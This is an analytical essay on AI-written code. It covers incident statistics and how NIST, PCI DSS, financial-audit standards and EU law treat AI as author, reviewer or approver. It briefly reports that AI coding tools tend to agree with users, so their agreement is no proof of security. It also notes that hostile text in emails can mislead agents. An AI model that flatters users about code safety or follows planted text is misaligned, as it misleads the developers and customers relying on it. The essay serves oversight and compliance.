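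*Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026), a November report, describes a study that found verification hasn't kept up with the shift to AI-generated code. The share of teams shipping such code doesn't measure how often it fails. Its effect is also harder to measure because few teams that don't ship it are left for comparison.

Faros AI, which also sells to software companies, has a stronger kind of evidence because it collected activity records instead of opinions. It followed 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams as the teams moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. The median review took more than five times as long, and 31.3% more pull requests merged with no review. Teams with mature engineering practices fared no better than the rest.

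Part of that rise may be because pull requests grew by 51% on average in the same data. If incidents grow in proportion to size, a rough correction still leaves a large increase, of about 2.3 times (3.4/1.51), for the same amount of changed code.

Following teams over time accounts for some differences between them, such as their industry or the age of their code, but not for things that changed while they adopted AI. A team may have taken up agents because of a deadline, a new product or fewer staff, any of which could also raise the number of incidents. It may also have started recording incidents more thoroughly. Anthropic's Claude Code team reports that its share of reverted changes fell as its output grew, though Anthropic sells the tool and a revert isn't an outage.

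DORA, Google's long-running research programme on software delivery, reached a milder conclusion in its 2025 report. Woodruff summarises it as finding that teams that use more AI tend to have higher throughput and lower stability, so they deliver more changes but have more trouble with them. The finding is a correlation between survey answers, because DORA asks software professionals about their own teams' work. Google pays for the research and sells AI coding tools, so an unfavourable result is more credible than it would be from a company that sells a fix for the instability. The models and tools have changed a lot since 2025.

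None of these studies can separate the effect of AI from the circumstances in which companies adopt it. A survey compares people who chose to use AI heavily with people who didn't, and it relies on them to judge what caused their incidents. A better study would trace each incident to the change that caused it, record whether an agent wrote that change, and compare agent-written and human-written changes of similar size and risk in the same codebase. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues came close. They found that agents' merged changes needed fixes somewhat more often than people's, but most of the bugs behind those fixes would never have caused an outage.

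The argument from volume needs fewer assumptions. If most outages start with a change, agents that produce more changes are likely to cause more outages, unless each change becomes safer. Woodruff cites a tracker that lists 63 major outages at four large cloud and network providers since 2020, 19 of them in 2026, and says most began with a change. The rise in 2026 has no established link to AI, and the tracker may record recent outages more completely than old ones.

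## What standards and law require

When AI-written code leaks data or causes an outage, an auditor, a regulator or a court may have to decide whether the company had checked the code properly. Few of the rules they would apply mention AI-written code. These rules hold people and companies responsible, never a model, but some let a model do much of the checking.

### Whether AI can count as author or reviewer

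| Rules | Whom they bind | Can AI write the code? | Can AI review it? | Can AI give the final approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government framework for secure software | Voluntary outside the US government | Yes | Yes, but as a tool | The organisation decides |
| Payment-card standard | Companies that handle card data, through contracts | Yes | Yes, as an automated review | Not where management must approve |
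| US standards for financial audits | Auditors of public companies, and indirectly those companies | Yes | Not specified | Only if the company can show that the control works |

The first row is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of recommended practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson) defines code review as a step in which "a person looks directly at the code to find issues". It calls the same work "code analysis" when a tool does it, and lets each organisation choose one or both. A company that relies entirely on an AI reviewer can therefore follow the framework, but it shouldn't tell customers that its code has had a code review as NIST defines it.

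NIST's supplement for generative AI, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, has limited relevance to AI-written code. NIST wrote it for companies that make or buy AI models and systems, and most of its advice concerns building a model safely. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues set no separate standard for AI-written code, and assume that organisations will evaluate all source code before using it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

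The draft of the main framework's next version, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), proposes a new practice for robust and reliable updates, the area where CrowdStrike failed in 2024. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026, and its *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed version 1.1 as final in May.

### The payment-card standard

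Contracts with banks and card networks usually require companies that handle card data to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which isn't itself a law. The standard requires a code review before custom software goes live, and the review can use "either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both", according to the copy on WithPCI, an independent site. An AI reviewer can therefore do the review.

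Stricter conditions apply if the company chooses manual review. The text on WithPCI requires review by "individuals other than the originating code author" who know about secure coding, followed by management approval. Oddly, a company that replaced its human reviewers with an automated review would no longer have to meet this requirement, though it would still need someone to approve the change under the standard's separate change-management rules.

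The term "originating code author" is also ambiguous when an agent wrote the code. If it means the agent, the developer who prompted the agent could be the only reviewer, but if it means the developer, a second person has to review the code. This matters because that developer is often the only person who examines the agent's pull request.

The second reading is safer. The requirement's stated objective is a review that nobody can bypass and that is effective at finding vulnerabilities, and a developer checking an agent's answer to their own prompt may share its misunderstanding of the request. The security company atsec has a similar policy for its own staff, quoted in the PCI Security Standards Council's *The AI Exchange*. It says that AI tools "shall not be used for authorship" and that the human author is always responsible for what they produce. The policy binds only atsec, but any company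 that adopted it would have to treat the human as the author.

The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, has been clearer about approval. Its *AI Principles* advises against giving AI any job that requires formal acceptance of responsibility, including "providing management-level authorization or approvals". Under these principles, AI may write, test and deploy software and inform a person's decision to approve it, but a company should not automate the whole path to production without human involvement. The council also recommends giving each AI system its own credentials, logging its actions and making one named person responsible for them.

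These principles are "guidance only", apart from the reminder that AI systems must comply with the council's existing standards. They also leave some room for machine approval. In an example about installing security patches, the council accepts that a responsible person might give blanket approval in advance if a risk analysis supports it. By the same reasoning, a policy that lets an AI reviewer merge spelling corrections could perhaps qualify, with the manager who signed it as the approver. This reasoning would be hard to apply to the invoice endpoint.

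### Change controls in financial audits

Financial auditors care about code because software calculates many of the numbers in a company's accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American public company's management must assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify its financial reports. Auditors of larger companies also test those controls. If a coding agent changes the program that calculates invoices, the change can affect reported revenue.

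The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates these auditors, lists "unauthorized changes to systems or programs" among the risks they should consider. It also warns that technical staff may gain more access than their duties require, which undermines separation of duties. These standards focus on whether someone with the right authority approved the change. They don't require a human author or specify whether the reviewer may be a model.

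Auditors typically sample changes and check each for a request, test results and approval by someone other than the developer. This method is weak when agents produce thousands of changes. If 2% of changes lack proper approval and an auditor examines 25 changes at random, the chance of finding at least one of these is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%.

Auditors can test an ordinary automated control a few times and assume it will keep working the same way until someone changes it. The board's standard AS 2201 even lets them rely on an earlier year's tests if the control hasn't changed and the company controls program changes well. An AI model's answers can vary, and its supplier may update it, so a company that lets a model approve billing changes would need to keep testing it. Requiring a person's approval for the few programs that feed the accounts is probably cheaper.

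### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force on 10 December 2024, is binding law for companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the law's two main parts are security requirements for products and a duty to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. The law defines a manufacturer as a person or company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, so a company that has an agent write its code is still the manufacturer.

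The security requirements include assessing a product's risks, protecting it against unauthorised access, testing it regularly, and not releasing it with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The last requirement could become more demanding as AI gets better at finding flaws. Freshfields (2026) notes that AI already helps attackers find weaknesses and exploit them faster. A company that runs an AI reviewer before release and ignores a correct finding would have trouble arguing that it didn't know about the flaw.

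These requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must report when it learns that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives these deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
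| Full notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month |

A day isn't long if an agent has copied the same mistake into several products, so reliable records of which agent wrote each change become more valuable.

The Commission published guidance on the law in July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the guidance as clarifying, among other things, which products the law covers. The guidance changed no duties or dates, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. Most online services fall outside the law unless a product depends on them to work. The company's invoice website would probably be exempt, but the same endpoint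 could be covered if an app the company sells relied on it.

### Who pays for defective software

The revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by defective products. Software, including AI, now counts as a product, and Inside Privacy explains that manufacturers are liable "regardless of fault", so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

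Under this rule, once a defect has hurt someone, a company that had two senior engineers read the code owes the same compensation as one that merged it unread. The exception for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would hardly cover a missing ownership check. Good checks are still worth their cost if they prevent the defect.

Review records can also matter in court. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but judges can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm the person suffered. Once the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements apply, breaking them could therefore make a compensation claim easier to win.

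The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to personal property, and the destruction or corruption of personal data files. It doesn't provide compensation for a privacy breach alone. Volunteers who release free software outside commercial activity are exempt, but a company that puts their code in its product is responsible for defects in that code.

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that, after a correction to the original text, the directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December. Only about a third of member states had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Someone in a country that misses the deadline generally can't sue a private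 company under the directive itself and may have to wait for the national law. As of September 2026, the EU had not postponed either this directive or the Cyber Resilience Act.

If the missing ownership check exposes EU customers' invoices, the company's first concern is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company would normally have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, and affected customers could claim compensation from the company, whichever agent wrote the endpoint. Its review records would help show whether its security had been adequate, but the GDPR doesn't specify how many people should have read the code.

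### Guidance from security agencies

National cyber security agencies have begun to address coding agents directly. The most specific guidance is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (October 2026). Vibe coding means describing a program in plain language and letting an AI tool write it. The centre tells users that "you remain responsible for directing the work and validating the results" and expects a person to review and approve the code.

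It recommends more review, testing and approval as the risk rises. An internal prototype without sensitive data needs less than a login system or a tool that handles personal information. The invoice endpoint would be closer to the stricter end.

The centre also warns that AI tools tend to agree with their users, so a tool's agreement doesn't prove that code is secure. It advises asking neutral questions, which don't suggest an answer. For example, "Which customers can download this invoice?" is better than "This is secure, isn't it?"

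In May, agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI agents in general. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists hostile text in emails among the risks. In its summary, the centre recommends introducing agents gradually, restricting their privileges, monitoring them continuously and limiting them to low-risk tasks. Companies where AI writes most of the production code are far from following the last recommendation.

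None of this guidance binds private companies by itself, but it may influence what customers, insurers and courts consider reasonable. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring, which earns money from compliance advice, tells organisations to anticipate rising compliance expectations and to keep records showing how they reduced the risks.

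### Should the rules be more specific?

The rules are fairly clear about who is responsible but vague about how much checking is enough. PCI DSS requires manual review to be effective at finding vulnerabilities but sets no minimum detection rate. A company could still show that a knowledgeable person other than the author reviewed the code, even if it never asked reviewers to look for security problems, a request that made a big difference in the experiment by Braz and colleagues.

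In *Vibe Coding and the Next Silent Cyber Risk*, Charpentier (2026) writes that an insurer deciding whether to cover a company needs to know who specified a function, who generated the code, who reviewed it and who approved its release, and whether the company could reconstruct all this after a loss. Charpentier worries less that AI adds bugs than that it obscures this history. Insurers can demand such records without a new law, and a company that wants a policy has a reason to supply them.

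Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has called for safeguards to be developed quickly so that AI coding tools become "a net positive for security". Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports that Horne also sees the tools as a chance to reduce vulnerabilities across the industry. He was appealing to security professionals, so his call doesn't amount to support for detailed regulation.

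NIST has deliberately avoided detailed rules. Booth and colleagues specify the results organisations should achieve and leave the methods to them, so that the framework suits companies of any size and any technology. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomes changes that give manufacturers more flexibility and make routine security fixes less likely to trigger disproportionate paperwork. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable, because a company that delays a fix to complete the paperwork leaves its customers exposed.

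Detailed rules for AI-written code could also go out of date quickly or reward the wrong thing. If a law required a person to approve every change, most approvals at Anthropic's volume would have to be quick. If it set a minimum catch rate for AI reviewers, whether a reviewer met it would depend heavily on the choice of test. The Linux kernel's labelling rule shows that even a simple requirement fails when nobody can check whether contributors follow it.

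Standards bodies could avoid most of these problems with a narrower rule that the person who asks an agent for a change counts as its author and can't be its only reviewer. This would remove the ambiguity in PCI DSS. Auditors could check compliance from account records if agents had their own accounts and the company logged who made each request. Companies could still exempt low-risk changes from human review. The rule wouldn't make the second person read carefully, but a requester who misunderstood the problem could no longer be the only person to review the resulting code.
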